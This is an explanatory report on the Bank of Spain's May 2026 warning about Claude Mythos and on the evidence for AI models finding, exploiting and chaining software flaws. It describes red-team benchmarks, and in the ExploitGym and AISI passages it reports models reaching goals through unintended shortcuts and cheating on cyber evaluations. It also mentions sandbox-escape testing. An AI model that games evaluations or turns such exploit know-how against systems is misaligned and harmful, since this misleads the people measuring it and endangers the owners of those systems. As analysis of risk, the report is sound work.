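# The Bank of Spain's May 2026 Warning on Claude Mythos and AI Discovery of Software Vulnerabilities

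## The Bank of Spain, software vulnerabilities and Claude Mythos

The Bank of Spain (Banco de España) is Spain's central bank and one of the two authorities that supervise the country's commercial banks. On 14 May 2026 it published the spring edition of its Financial Stability Report, a half-yearly assessment of risks to the Spanish financial system, which included five pages on cyber attacks. In Box 5.3 of that analysis, *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026), the Bank warned that new artificial intelligence (AI) models could sharply cut the time between the discovery of a software flaw and an attack that uses it. Claude Mythos, a model made by the US company Anthropic, prompted the warning. The Bank asked for international coordination, and for firms outside the United States to get access to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using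 Mythos in defence, or to something like it. It said it had no evidence of an immediate systemic threat, meaning a threat to the working of the financial system as a whole.

### What the Bank can order and what it can only say

The European Central Bank (ECB) has set monetary policy for Spain and the rest of the euro area since Spain adopted the euro in 1999. The Bank of Spain helps carry out that policy, issues banknotes, compiles statistics and helps payment systems run smoothly. Its website also lists three legal functions that are relevant here: promoting the stability of the financial system, supervising banks, and advising the government and preparing reports and studies.

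The Bank of Spain has shared the supervision of banks with the ECB since 2014 through the euro area's Single Supervisory Mechanism. The ECB directly supervises banks classed as significant because of their size or economic weight, and national authorities supervise the rest. At the end of 2025, according to the Bank's *Supervision Report 2025*, Spain had ten significant banking groups, which held 89% of the system's €4.5 trillion in assets. The Bank directly supervised 56 smaller groups and individual banks, but the ECB can take over direct supervision of any of them at any time, according to the Bank's *Banking supervision and authorisations in Spain*.

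The Bank still has a good deal of influence over the big ten. Just under half of its 565 supervisory staff work in the joint teams that examine them. Its Governor sits on the ECB's Governing Council, and its head of banking supervision sits on the ECB's Supervisory Board. But these are the banks that would matter most in a systemic cyber attack, and the Bank of Spain is only one of the participants in European decisions about them.

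Some supervisory measures are binding. After reviewing a bank, supervisors send it a letter that can require it to hold more capital than the legal minimum. The Bank of Spain can also penalise institutions, a power that the *Supervision Report 2025* describes as a key complement to supervision, and it can set requirements for the whole banking sector. In October 2025, for example, it decided to raise the countercyclical capital buffer from 0.5% to 1%, starting in October 2026. Banks build up this extra capital in good times and can draw on it in bad times.

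A financial stability report has no such force. Banco de España's *Financial Stability Report (Autumn 2026)* (2026), the calendar entry for the following edition, describes the series as analysing risks to the financial system and the profitability and solvency of Spanish banks, and presenting the Bank's policy for the system as a whole. The spring edition, for instance, gives reasons for keeping the increase in the capital buffer, but the October 2025 decision is what requires banks to hold the capital.

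Box 5.3 had no decision of that kind behind it and did not require any bank to repair its software faster. The binding European rules on banks' technology are mainly in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The Bank also could not require an American company to open a programme to Spanish firms. It was slightly better placed on international coordination because it takes part in the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and which Box 5.3 proposed as one forum for the work. The box is best read as an attempt at persuasion by an institution that had expertise and good contacts but very little power to impose requirements on this subject.

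Box 5.3 is one of eight boxes, or short studies set apart from the main text, in Banco de España's *Financial Stability Report. Spring 2026* (2026). It is the last of three in the chapter on risk analysis and follows one on what a steep rise in oil prices would do to banks.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

The report uses the word "vulnerability" in two senses. In most chapters it means, by Banco de España's definition, economic and financial conditions that make a risk more likely or its impact greater, such as Spain's high public debt. In Box 5.3 it means a flaw in software or hardware that someone can use to make a system do what its owner does not allow.

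Most programming errors are not vulnerabilities in this sense. A misplaced button, for example, is annoying but not dangerous. But suppose a program sets aside memory for a hundred characters and never checks how many a visitor sends. A visitor who sends a thousand will overwrite whatever is stored next to that space. The program may only crash, but if the visitor has chosen the characters carefully, it may start to run the visitor's instructions.

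Choosing them well is the hard part, and it takes a different skill from noticing the missing check. An exploit is a working method, often a small program, that makes use of a vulnerability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, also distinguishes the two skills and says a successful attacker needs both, first to find a weakness and then to design an exploit for it. A tool that also builds exploits leaves attackers with much less to do than one that only gives them a list of flaws to start from.

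One exploit is often not enough, because a well-built system has several layers of protection. Attackers therefore combine exploits into a chain. The Bank gives a three-step example in a footnote to Box 5.3. The first exploit gets the attacker into a system. The second raises the attacker's privileges, say from ordinary user to administrator. The third takes data out. An engineer who studied each flaw alone might think it minor, because the first gives access only to an account with few privileges and the second is useless to someone who isn't already in the system. Together, they let an attacker steal data. This is why the Bank paid so much attention to the chaining of exploits, and why the number of flaws is a poor guide to danger.

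A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. The developer writes it, but every organisation that runs the software then has to install it. A bank will want to test it first, because a faulty update can stop payments, just as an attack can. This whole process is called remediation. Until a firm has finished it, the flaw remains on its machines, even if the developer has published a patch.

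A zero-day vulnerability is one that the developer does not know about and for which no fix exists, so the developer has had zero days to deal with it. The Bank's footnote ties the term to the moment when an attacker exploits the flaw. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the model, uses it for any previously undiscovered flaw, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Anthropic's reports of thousands of zero-days therefore count discovered flaws. The paper uses "N-day" for a flaw that is publicly known but that many users have not yet patched. For a bank that is slow to install updates, an N-day can be just as dangerous as a zero-day, and it is easier for an attacker to learn about.

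### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It is a general-purpose large language model in the company's Claude family, a system trained on huge quantities of text that can write, reason and program. Carlini and colleagues write that they did not explicitly train it to attack software, and that the ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. Staff had been using an early version internally since 24 February, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report of test results published with the announcement, attributed the decision against general release "largely" to the model's cyber security skills. It argued that these skills serve attack and defence equally well, so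 a general release could also speed up attacks. A footnote adds that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require the decision. Six weeks later, in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) were more specific about the motive, writing that their greatest concern in testing had been the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an exploit and then join those blocks into a complete attack.

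On the same day, the company announced Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations access to the model for defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and the bank JPMorganChase, and mentioned more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to search their own programs and open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse, and repair the flaws they found before models of similar ability became common. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted to offer models of that class to everyone eventually, once it had safeguards that could detect and block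 their most dangerous outputs. Later in 2026 it partly did so, releasing one new model in two forms: Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as cyber security, and Claude Mythos 5, without those safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners.

### From the announcement to the Bank's report

The Bank of Spain published its report 37 days after Anthropic's announcement and was far from the first authority to react. On 7 April, the day of the announcement, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, met the heads of Wall Street banks at the Treasury in Washington. They wanted to make sure that the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*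 (2026).

European supervisors followed about a week later. On 15 April, a source told Reuters that ECB supervisors were gathering information about the model and would question bankers about it (*ECB to quiz bankers about risks of Anthropic's new AI model*, 2026). The same month, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested the model on simulated attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described a step up from earlier models but left open whether Mythos could break into well-defended systems. The page is undated, but Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* covered the test in April.

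On 23 April, Jacobo Díaz García, chief financial officer of the Spanish bank Bankinter, said on an earnings call that Claude Mythos might be a new tool for attackers but was also one for defenders. S&P Global collected his remarks along with those of other banks.

The Bank of Spain closed its data on 29 April, 22 days after Anthropic's announcement. When writing Box 5.3, the Bank could therefore have read that announcement, the system card and the technical post, but not the exploit measurements that Cheng and colleagues published on 22 May. It also could not have known how quickly developers would patch the flaws that Mythos had found. Later evidence can show whether the argument in Box 5.3 was right, but it would be unfair to blame the Bank for leaving that evidence out.

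The ECB commented again the day before the report appeared, when Frank Elderson, vice-chair of its Supervisory Board, gave an interview to its newsletter (ECB, *Market fragmentation is banks' real constraint*, 2026). Aaj News' *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026) reports that he urged euro-area banks to prepare quickly for attacks aided by Mythos or similar tools, and confirmed that they did not have access to the model. "Lack of access is not an excuse for inaction," he said.

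The Bank of Spain published its report on Thursday 14 May, and Aguado (2026) covered it for Reuters the same day in *Bank of Spain calls for access to advanced AI tools*. The article first calls Glasswing an AI model, but later correctly describes it as a limited-access programme linked to Mythos. Daniel Pérez Cid, the Bank's director of financial stability, is quoted in the article as saying that the Bank had already discussed the risks of the new models with Spanish lenders, though he did not elaborate.

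## What the May 2026 report said and how strongly

In Box 5.3, Banco de España made an argument in several steps, and it was more confident of some than of others. The numbering below is not the Bank's. The first four steps are premises and the last three are conclusions. The note after each shows whether the Bank asserted it, made it conditional or doubted it.

1. Claude Mythos finds flaws automatically and combines them into exploit chains, which drastically cuts the time between finding a flaw and using it. (Doubted: the evidence came from Anthropic, and nobody had fully validated it.)
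2. Faster exploitation on a larger scale could lead to more synchronised and extensive waves of cyber attacks. (Conditional: the Bank was describing "adverse scenarios".)
3. A great many firms use the same operating systems and rely on a few critical suppliers of software and hardware. (Asserted.) If AI became highly capable at cyber attacks, this shared dependence would make operational risk more systemic. (Conditional.)
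4. Other tools with advanced capabilities will probably appear and spread widely, including to malicious users. (Asserted, softened only by the word "likely".)
5. Containing the systemic side of the risk will require close international coordination. (Asserted.)
6. Firms outside the United States need access to Project Glasswing or something similar. (Asserted.)
7. Banks, supervisors and technology providers have a limited window in which to prepare, and they should use it. (Asserted.)

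The Bank's conclusions are much firmer than its premises. It called wider access "necessary" because of abilities that it had itself described as unvalidated. The call to prepare is still easy to defend, because faster software repair also helps against ordinary attackers and would be useful even if Mythos proved disappointing. The request for access needs a different justification. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's claims properly without using the model, so doubt about those claims is a reason to ask for access, even though an overrated model would be of little use in itself. In the same passage, the Bank also asked for global mechanisms to test new technologies and share the findings.

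The Bank's warning depends heavily on the claim that other models with similar abilities will follow. The Bank argued that even if Mythos proved no better than its rivals, it would still be another step in the steady improvement of the tools available to attackers, so the warning would hold even if Anthropic had exaggerated. But the Bank offered little evidence that other models will follow. It gave no measurements of them and cited no research on how quickly such abilities spread, relying only on the general experience that technological advances tend to proliferate.

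Anthropic's technical account contained a better argument, which the Bank did not use. If Mythos became good at attacking software as a by-product of general improvements, other developers pursuing the same improvements may well end up with the same skill without trying to. The Bank described Mythos only as a model designed for advanced reasoning and programming.

The Bank also acknowledged that faster attackers do not necessarily make the financial system less safe, because defenders can use the same models. A bank could, for example, use AI to find vulnerabilities while a system is still being designed. The Bank judged the overall balance between attack and defence to be "uncertain", so its argument supports a warning that the financial system could become less safe, but not a forecast that it will.

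### The Bank's doubts about Anthropic's account

Soon after describing what Mythos can do, Banco de España stressed the main caveat, that the available information was limited to Anthropic's own announcements. It added that the disclosure might partly serve as "commercial positioning" in a highly competitive market. This suspicion is reasonable, because a company that calls its model too capable for general release is also advertising that capability to customers and investors. The claim could still be true, and the Bank did not say it was false.

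The Bank was slightly out of date in treating Anthropic as the only source of information on Mythos, because the AI Security Institute had tested the model in April. But that test did not show how Mythos would perform against well-defended systems, so the Bank was still right that nobody had fully validated it.

Later in the box, the Bank criticised AI developers in general for disclosing too little. It cited the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT. Large language models met 41% of the index's requirements on average, 17 percentage points less than in 2024.

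The Bank hedged its claim about speed inconsistently. In one sentence of Box 5.3, it stated as fact that Mythos drastically reduces the time between identification of a flaw and its malicious use. In the figure comparing AI with quantum computing, it wrote only that AI "could" do so. In the executive summary, it wrote that recent advances in AI "could already be increasing risks" by making flaws much quicker to find and exploit. The summary does not mention Mythos or Anthropic, so someone who read only the summary would not have known that this cautious statement about AI in general rested largely on one company's account.

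In its conclusions, the Bank warned against "alarmist interpretations" and wrote that it had no evidence of an immediate systemic threat from models such as Mythos or from quantum computing. That alone is limited comfort, because if nearly all the information comes from one developer, a lack of evidence may only mean that few people have been able to look. But the Bank also thought that isolated incidents were unlikely to matter much for financial stability, and that a crisis would take severe, prolonged attacks on several banks or their shared suppliers at once. It limited this reassurance to the present, and went on to warn that technology spreads quickly and that the time to prepare is short.

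### Where cyber risk ranked

Banco de España sorts the risks to Spanish financial stability into four groups: geopolitical, financial market, other macroeconomic and emerging risks. Cyber risk is in the last group, with crypto-assets and climate risks. The Bank states that the other macroeconomic risks would have less impact than the geopolitical and market risks, but it does not say this about the emerging risks. Ranking them low is therefore an inference from their place at the end of the list, and a risk can be "emerging" because it is new and hard to measure rather than because it is small.

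The executive summary also suggests that Banco de España was more worried about AI's effect on share prices than about AI-assisted attacks on banks' computers. It covers such attacks, together with quantum computing, in one short paragraph at the very end of its discussion of risks. Before that, it discusses at greater length the danger AI poses to financial markets. AI might make some companies' business models obsolete, and AI firms might fail to deliver the productivity gains that investors were counting on.

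The main text also describes how AI could increase cyber risk without being used in an attack. Tools that make software cheaper to develop had already hurt the share prices of companies that sell software as a service. Banco de España thought some of the financial sector's traditional technology suppliers might disappear as a result. Banks that were slow to replace them could face new operational risks, especially if they were already behind on cyber security.

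The same chapter gives incident figures from before Mythos. In 2025 the institutions the Bank supervises, which include payment and electronic money firms as well as banks, reported 92 significant technology incidents and classified only nine as malicious. System failures and external events were the most common types. The count doesn't measure severity, and one bad attack could do more damage than dozens of outages. Still, it helps explain why the Bank put cyber risks and ordinary technology failures under one heading. The Bank called them a structural challenge that needs stable resources, and said banks should not cut those resources in a crisis or when profits fall.

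Banco de España's *External information on financial stability risks and vulnerabilities* (2026), Box 5.1 of the report, describes a survey the Bank sent in February 2026 to the chief risk officers of Spanish banks and to market analysts. The survey asked them to name the three main risks to the financial stability of the Spanish economy over the next two years. Geopolitical risk came first by a wide margin, followed by a fall in asset prices, weaker economic growth and high public debt, all at similar levels. Cyber risk ranked sixth of seven categories, after inflation and monetary policy and ahead only of "other". Those who named it were thinking particularly of attacks connected with geopolitical conflicts.

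The survey reveals little about Mythos, because respondents answered about two months before Anthropic announced the model. They also answered before the war in Iran began. Each could choose only three risks, so some might have left out cyber attacks despite considering them a serious danger. Banco de España also insisted that the survey should not be read as its own analysis. The survey does show that cyber risk was a secondary concern for these specialists shortly before the announcement.

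### The comparison with quantum computing

Box 5.3 covers quantum computing as well as AI. A quantum computer uses quantum mechanics to solve certain problems far faster than an ordinary computer can. The main worry is about public-key cryptography, which protects much of the world's financial traffic. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a private key, which decrypts it. The keys are mathematically related, but working out the private key from the public one is extremely hard for an ordinary computer. It would be much easier for a sufficiently powerful quantum computer.

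The Bank of Spain thought that quantum computing might eventually matter even more for cyber security than AI, but that it was further off and less certain.

| | AI | Quantum computing |
|---|---|---|
| Maturity | High in general applications, with cyber security skills still emerging | Low to medium, with few applications outside experiments |
| Effect on cyber security | Faster discovery and exploitation of flaws, but also better defences | Could break current cryptography, mainly in systems that have not moved to newer standards |
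| Time still needed | One to three years | Medium to long term |
| Probability | High | Medium to low |

The "high" in the last row comes from the Bank's comparison of operational risks, meaning risks to the working of firms' systems and processes. The Bank's reasons for the rating were that AI has low barriers to entry, runs on existing infrastructure and is spreading quickly among both legitimate and malicious users. These are good reasons to expect attackers to use AI, but they do not make a financial crisis likely, so the rating is compatible with the Bank's statement that it saw no immediate systemic threat.

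Two papers from March 2026 had made the quantum risk more credible. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush and colleagues estimated the resources a quantum computer would need to break a type of public-key cryptography that protects cryptocurrencies. Cain and colleagues stated their result in their title, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*. Shor's algorithm is the best-known quantum method for breaking public-key cryptography, and a qubit is the basic unit of a quantum computer.

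Banco de España concluded from the two papers that attacks on certain public-key schemes might need far fewer resources than earlier estimates had suggested. The new figures are also estimates, and engineers have yet to overcome large practical problems, including error correction and the extreme physical conditions in which quantum computers operate. The Bank judged that the risk was not imminent but had come closer. It wanted banks to know where their systems use cryptography, because replacing it everywhere will take a great deal of work and planning.

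The Bank continued this work in October, when it announced closer cooperation with the Bank of Portugal on cyber risks and the move to quantum cryptography (Banco de España, 2026).

The Bank described AI as finding faults in software and quantum computers as threatening the mathematics of encryption, but by December that division looked doubtful. El Plural's *España ante la amenaza de la IA* (2026) reports that American warnings about AI's ability to break current encryption had led Spain to speed up its plans for renewing the digital security of its public administration. In May, the Bank had already written that flaws in software libraries might let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt private communications. Such flaws are a much smaller problem than a weakness in the encryption method itself, because a developer can patch a program, whereas a broken method has to be replaced wherever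 anyone uses it. If AI can find weaknesses in encryption methods, some of the danger that the Bank placed in the medium to long term may arrive sooner.

### How officials and Reuters presented the warning

Governor José Luis Escrivá said in Tarragona on 9 May, five days before the report appeared, that recent developments in AI "force us to reassess the robustness of our financial infrastructure and our cybersecurity", according to PYMNTS's *ECB Governor Sounds Warnings on AI and Stablecoins* (2026), which relied on a Bloomberg report. His language was stronger than that of Box 5.3 in the Bank's report, which said that advances in AI and quantum computing "could" speed up the development of hacking tools, and that this would require "at least a partial reassessment" of security strategies.

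The presentation on 14 May had quite a different emphasis. Pérez Cid (2026), in *Informe de Estabilidad Financiera de primavera de 2026*, did not mention Mythos, Anthropic or Glasswing in any of his 47 slides. Cyber risk appeared only in two bullet points on a summary slide, as an emerging risk and with a note that incidents can affect banks' reputation and liquidity. The neighbouring box in the report, on a steep rise in oil prices, got six slides. The slides may not include everything Pérez Cid said, and he did mention the Bank's talks with Spanish lenders about the new models. He gave no details, so his remark shows only that the talks had begun, not what the Bank asked the lenders to do. Still, the slides suggest that the Bank did not regard Mythos as the main news in its report.

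Aguado's Reuters article put the request for wider access in its first sentence. It kept the warning's qualifications, saying that the new tools "could" make flaws easier to exploit and that systemic effects belonged to "adverse scenarios". But it left out the statement that there was no evidence of an immediate systemic threat, as well as the Bank's doubts about Anthropic's account. Each sentence about the danger was fair to the Bank, but these omissions made the article as a whole more alarming than Box 5.3.

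Widening the Glasswing programme would give more organisations Mythos itself, which could also help an attacker. This makes the Bank's request much more awkward than a request for a harmless security product. The article obscures this by referring to "protective artificial intelligence models such as Anthropic's Glasswing", which suggests that the Bank wanted a separate, purely defensive model.

### Earlier and later editions

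The Bank had written about cyber risk well before Mythos. In spring 2025 it examined the subject at length, including how an attack might cause a financial crisis. It considered the most plausible route to be a loss of confidence after a severe and long-lasting incident, followed by sudden withdrawals and a widespread liquidity shortage. The general order of the Bank's concerns was also familiar from the spring 2025 edition. Santander's *Spain*, a summary of that edition, puts geopolitics first and market corrections second among its four main areas of risk.

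Banco de España's *Financial Stability Report. Autumn 2025* (2025) repeated this analysis briefly and fairly calmly. The Bank said cyber incidents could certainly disrupt operations, but found it "less certain" that they could do lasting damage to financial stability. Even in the bad scenario, it expected technical countermeasures, coordination among supervisors and emergency liquidity from central banks to limit the damage. In its only sentence on AI, the Bank wrote that advances in AI and quantum computing could lead to both new forms of attack and more sophisticated defences. It gave at least as much attention to geopolitically motivated attacks, which it thought could be more disruptive than cyber crime.

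Six months after the autumn edition, the Bank had moved from what AI might do one day to what it "may already" be doing, and had expanded its discussion from a single sentence to most of a five-page box. Its basic view of the danger had changed much less. It still treated cyber risk as an emerging risk that could lead to a crisis through a loss of confidence and a flight of funds. Neither Box 5.3 nor the cyber passage in the main text mentions central bank liquidity, which the autumn edition had relied on for reassurance. Nothing suggests that the Bank had stopped believing in it, and the omission may simply reflect the box's focus on technology.

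The Bank published the next edition on 3 December 2026, according to La Crónica del Henares' *Banco de España* (2026). Europa Press covered it the same day in *Banco de España avisa de que geopolítica, IA y deuda pueden desatar* (2026). The Bank's calendar page, *Informe de Estabilidad Financiera (Otoño 2026)* (2026), is dated 25 November, but that appears to be when the Bank put the page online.

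A search did not find the text of the December edition's passage on cyber risk, so it is unclear whether the Bank strengthened, softened or dropped its warning about Mythos. The press coverage describes other worries. La Crónica del Henares lists four connected risks: energy, AI, the rising cost of public debt and weak public finances. AI is on the list because of a possible investment bubble. Losses on AI investments could raise borrowing costs worldwide, and the shock could spread to some countries' government debt.

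The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, gives AI-assisted attacks more space, including a 14-page special feature called "Decoding the cyber-AI nexus". Its foreword states without hedging that rising cyber threats and heavy reliance on a few outside providers are increasing operational risk for companies and public authorities.

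## The evidence on what Mythos can do

The Bank's argument begins with the premise that Mythos was a real advance in finding and exploiting software flaws. Discussions of the model often treat four abilities as one: finding a flaw, building an exploit for it, chaining exploits, and attacking a live network whose owners are watching and can respond. The evidence that Mythos was ahead of earlier models is strong for building and chaining exploits, much weaker for finding flaws, and almost absent for attacks on defended networks.

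### Finding flaws

Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an isolated computing environment without internet access and asked Mythos Preview to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to test possible flaws, and either reported a flaw with a demonstration or reported that there was none. Many copies worked at once on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain something interesting. A final copy checked whether each finding was real and worth reporting. Mythos Preview found almost all the flaws this way, without human help after the opening instruction.

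The search turned up flaws in every major operating system and web browser, as well as in media software, cryptography libraries and web applications. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, which would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, was much worse because it could give anyone on the internet complete control of certain servers. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, would have been hard to exploit at all. The ages of these flaws show that people and automated tools had missed them for a long time, but are a poor guide to how dangerous they were.

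Most of the published examples are errors in how a program handles memory. Carlini and colleagues chose these partly because automated tools can confirm them almost perfectly. Mistakes in a program's logic, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in, are harder to confirm, so the published evidence is strongest for memory errors.

At the time of the announcement, Anthropic had thousands of findings that the model rated high or critical in severity, but its contractors had manually reviewed only 198 reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. In a May update, Anthropic reported results for 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical and that security firms, or occasionally Anthropic itself, had since assessed. Of these, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to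 Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Claude's ratings with those of the software's maintainers about five months into the project. Among the flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The samples differ, so these figures don't show a decline in accuracy, but they suggest that the model often found real flaws and overstated their severity.

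As of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 candidate flaws on its public disclosure dashboard, including some found by other Claude models. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be valid, a broad category that includes flaws someone had already reported and others that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic had sent 5,087 findings to maintainers, who had responded to 3,635 and patched 629.

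Developers may respond to a report without agreeing that the flaw is real, so patches are the best available measure of how many flaws they have confirmed. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, put the number of patches at 97 on 22 May. The November figure is far higher, but still only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. It is a minimum for the number of real flaws, because maintainers who are short of time may leave some unpatched.

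Outsiders have had trouble checking even these numbers. Garrity noticed that the dashboard counted 421 patched findings when Anthropic's detailed ledger showed 202. Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company was withholding details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. To compensate, it has published a digital fingerprint of each hidden report, so that anyone can later check that the report has not changed, though not that the flaw is real.

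Schneier, a well-known security expert, flatly denied that Mythos was better than earlier models at finding flaws. Curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, is only one program, but it is a fair test of the claim that Mythos finds what other models miss, because its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos examined the code. Mythos reported five findings. By Garrity's account, three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a vulnerability, which Epoch AI describes as low in severity. Epoch AI also quotes curl's lead maintainer, who saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

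A startup called AISLE went further and claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because recognising a flaw that someone else has already located is much easier than finding it in a large program.

On the other side, Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's credits for Glasswing participants probably led to far more spending on searches, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos as good as elite security researchers, though Mythos did not find any entirely new kinds of flaw.

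A direct comparison by the security company XBOW is more useful, and it shows a real improvement, at least on websites. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (Rodríguez Fernández, 2026), a paper for the Spanish research institute Funcas, reports that in XBOW's live tests on web applications, Mythos missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code.

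Overall, Epoch AI judged that Mythos was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models already were too. It thought Mythos's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and picking out the flaws that matter. The evidence fits the claim about false alarms better than the claim about picking out important flaws. The curl maintainers remarked on how few false alarms there were, although four of the five findings were not vulnerabilities. The severity ratings, however, were clearly too high.

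### What CyberGym measures

Rodríguez Fernández argues that advanced AI has crossed a threshold that turns cyber risk into a systemic risk for banks. His evidence for the threshold is Mythos's score of 83.1% on the CyberGym benchmark. This matches Anthropic's system card, which gives 0.83 for Mythos and 0.67 for Opus 4.6.

CyberGym consists of 1,507 known vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The model gets a general description of each one and has one attempt to write something that crashes the faulty program. An attempt succeeds only if the crash does not also happen in the patched version.

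The model does not have to discover an unknown flaw, because it is given a description of the kind of flaw to look for. It also does not have to turn the resulting crash into something an attacker could use. Cheng and colleagues point out that such a demonstration shows that a flaw is reachable, but not that anyone could do harm with it. CyberGym does not test chaining flaws together or attacking networks.

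The benchmark also has little room left to measure improvement. Epoch AI estimated that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, which would cap scores at about 95%, and suspected that the real cap is lower. It also used an updated score of 74% for Opus 4.6, taken from a later Anthropic system card, which cuts Mythos's lead over that model from 16 percentage points to nine. A lead of that size in reproducing known crashes is weak evidence for a claim about the stability of the banking system.

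### Building and chaining exploits

The evidence for Mythos's ability to build exploits is much stronger. The table gives results from three tests in which the model started from a known flaw and had to build a full exploit, one that runs the attacker's own instructions.

| Test | Conditions | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Known crashes, with the browser's outer defences removed | 181 successes in 250 attempts | 2 successes in several hundred attempts |
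| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in the V8 engine of Google's Chrome browser, with defences on | 21 flaws exploited | None |
| ExploitGym | 898 known flaws, with defences off | 157 flaws exploited | 15 flaws exploited |

Carlini and colleagues give the most prominence to the Firefox result, but almost all of the 181 successes relied on the same two flaws, according to the system card. Anthropic therefore repeated the test without those flaws. Mythos still did better than the older models, and across both versions of the test it exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and that unreliably. The advance is real but narrower than it appears from the count of 181 successes against two. None of the exploits would have been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer, because the test left out the protections that surround this part of the browser.

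ExploitBench is more convincing. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built it and left the standard defences on. A program checks 16 separate steps on the way to a full exploit, so a model cannot get credit for a plausible explanation alone. Under the same conditions, no other model completed an exploit, though one completed two with the help of its developer's proprietary software. Anthropic ran the tests on its own models, but the researchers checked the results and transcripts. This makes the results much better evidence than a company's announcement, though not fully independent.

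In ExploitGym, Mythos had two hours for each flaw and succeeded with 157 of 898. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow a full exploit under these conditions, so Mythos succeeded with roughly a quarter of those it could have exploited. It reached the goal another 69 times through a flaw other than the assigned one, but the creators did not count these as full successes. Such shortcuts are a general problem in this field. In July, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its own cyber evaluations, according to its blog.

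Epoch AI built an index from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to build exploits. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. The intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos's lead over its closest rival is uncertain. Some early comparisons showed no lead, partly because they used an internal version of Mythos that was weaker than the one Glasswing participants received.

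The evidence on chaining comes mainly from Anthropic. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos combined two, three or four flaws in Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user's account complete control of the system. They also describe a chain of four flaws in a web browser. Two companies in Glasswing, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, also reported that Mythos could combine minor flaws into a serious attack.

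Anthropic disclosed some failures. Mythos found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but Linux's layered defences kept it from exploiting any of them remotely, even after several thousand scans. It also found a flaw in software that keeps customers apart on shared cloud computers, but could not turn it into a working exploit. Some of the browser attacks needed Anthropic's staff to help the model make its first exploits more severe.

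### Attacking a network

A criminal who wants to rob or disrupt a bank needs more than an exploit. They have to get in, work out how the network is laid out, move from one machine to another and avoid detection for long enough to do damage.

The best independent evidence comes from tests the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in April. AISI first used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI then had it attack a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus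 4.6.

These networks were easy targets because AISI gave the model access to them at the start, nobody was defending them, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside them. In the system card, Anthropic reports similar results from outside testers who had an early version. That version also failed to find any new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, an environment designed to keep a program confined.

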